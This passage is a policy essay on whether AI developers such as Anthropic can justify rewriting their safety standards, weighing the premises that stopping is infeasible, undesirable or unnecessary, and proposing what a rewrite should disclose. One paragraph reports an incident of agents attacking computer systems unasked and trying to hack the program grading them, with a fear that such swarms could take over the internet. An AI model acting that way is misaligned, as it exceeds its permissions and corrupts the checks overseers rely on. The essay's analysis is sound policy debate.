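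The claim that stopping is infeasible would be hard to maintain if Amodei's plan succeeded. He wants outside evaluators in every frontier company, common limits on the speed of progress in democratic countries, and an agreement with authoritarian governments to the extent that it can be verified. Institutions that could enforce a speed limit could also enforce most of a halt, and inspectors would probably find it easier to check that nobody is training a frontier model than that everyone is training one slowly. The claim would also be weaker if a leading Chinese developer accepted a conditional pause.

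The claim that stopping is undesirable would be weaker if authoritarian states were too far behind to use a pause to build AI first. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei himself argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The claim would also be weaker if existing or specialised models could produce most of the medical benefits, because people could then have those benefits without the dangerous system.

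Amodei has already given up one argument against slowing down. In the September essay he recalls that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangerous ones. He compares this to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thinks current models are informative enough that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind as people should, by explaining how the evidence had changed and recommending a slowdown as a result, although he still opposes a halt.

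The claim that AI can be built safely is the hardest to test, because no single failure would disprove it. The September essay describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He treats the incident as a reason to build more carefully, and it may be one, but someone who doubted that AI could be built safely would also have predicted it. Stronger evidence against the claim would be failures that return after developers fix the apparent cause, or alignment methods that work on one generation of models and fail on the next.

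Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop building if it no longer believed it could do so safely, but he does not say what would change its mind. At the review in January, Anthropic may extend its delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress on safety and security, but it gives no test for judging that progress.

The promise to stop also conflicts with the company's reason for dropping its pledge. If stopping alone leaves the world less safe, as Anthropic argued in February, that may still be true after the company discovers that nobody can build AI safely, because its rivals would carry on. But if stopping alone would be right in that case, what rivals do is not a sufficient reason to continue. Karnofsky also thinks a lone pause could be right in some circumstances, and has listed them in a private document.

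### When every failed premise favours the builder

A company that wants to build AI can go ahead whichever premise is wrong, whether because the risk is lower than people feared, because a higher risk is acceptable, or because rivals would build anyway. It therefore has little reason to find out which of these is true, and when a critic refutes one, it can switch to another.

Switching can be honest, because a single false premise is enough to defeat the argument against building. But the company should become less confident each time it switches. In the earlier example, the chance that at least one premise is false was 58 percent. If critics show that one premise is true, the chance drops to 44 percent, and if they show that two are, it drops to 25 percent. A company that is just as sure after losing two arguments was probably not relying on them. The company should also change what it does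 about the standard. If it planned to relax a requirement because the risk was low, and now says only that rivals will build anyway, it has lost its reason for the rewrite and should admit the breach instead.

When a company has an interest in a conclusion, its word is weaker evidence for that conclusion, but it is not evidence against it. Suppose a company would certainly announce that restraint is infeasible if that were true, and would have a 95 percent chance of announcing it even if it were false. Someone who thought the claim was 25 percent likely before the announcement should think it only about 26 percent likely afterwards.

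Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that no single developer can solve the problem. Habryka, who wants the company to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, agrees that the old policy could not work. Their agreement is better evidence on both points than anything Anthropic's executives have said, because none of the three shares the company's interest. Even if both points are true, the risk of building may still be unacceptable.

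### What a justified rewrite should state

A developer that rewrites its standard should name the premise it believes has failed, publish the evidence, and say in advance what would make it restore the old requirement.

| Premise said to have failed | Evidence to publish | What would reverse the change |
|---|---|---|
| The risk estimate | Test results that a dangerous system would probably not have produced, checked by outsiders | A stated rate of failure in later tests, or an incident of a stated kind |
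| The bar | The new figure, the benefits that justify it, and how the people at risk were able to accept or reject it | Smaller benefits than expected, or a vote against the new figure |
| The feasibility of restraint | The offers the developer made to its rivals, and their replies | Rivals accept a pause that each side can verify |

In the last case, the standard should stay as it is, and the developer should publish the evidence as its explanation for breaching the standard.

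Version 3.0 meets part of this test. Anthropic named a premise and, in the commitments that depend on competitors, said roughly when it would become stricter again. The evidence is weaker, because the company was predicting a situation that had not occurred and did not describe any offer to its rivals that they had refused. The conditions for becoming stricter also require clear or strong evidence about other companies' models and safeguards. Karnofsky concedes that such evidence is very hard to get, so Anthropic may never have to become stricter.

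An expiry date would make it harder for a lowered standard to stay low by default. The old requirement would return after, say, six months unless the developer showed again that the premise was false. Outside evaluators should judge whether the developer had shown this, since it would face the same pressure that Karnofsky described. Anthropic could soon try this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company intends to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January, the same month it will decide whether to extend its delay. It could state at that time which results would lead it to resume and which to wait longer.
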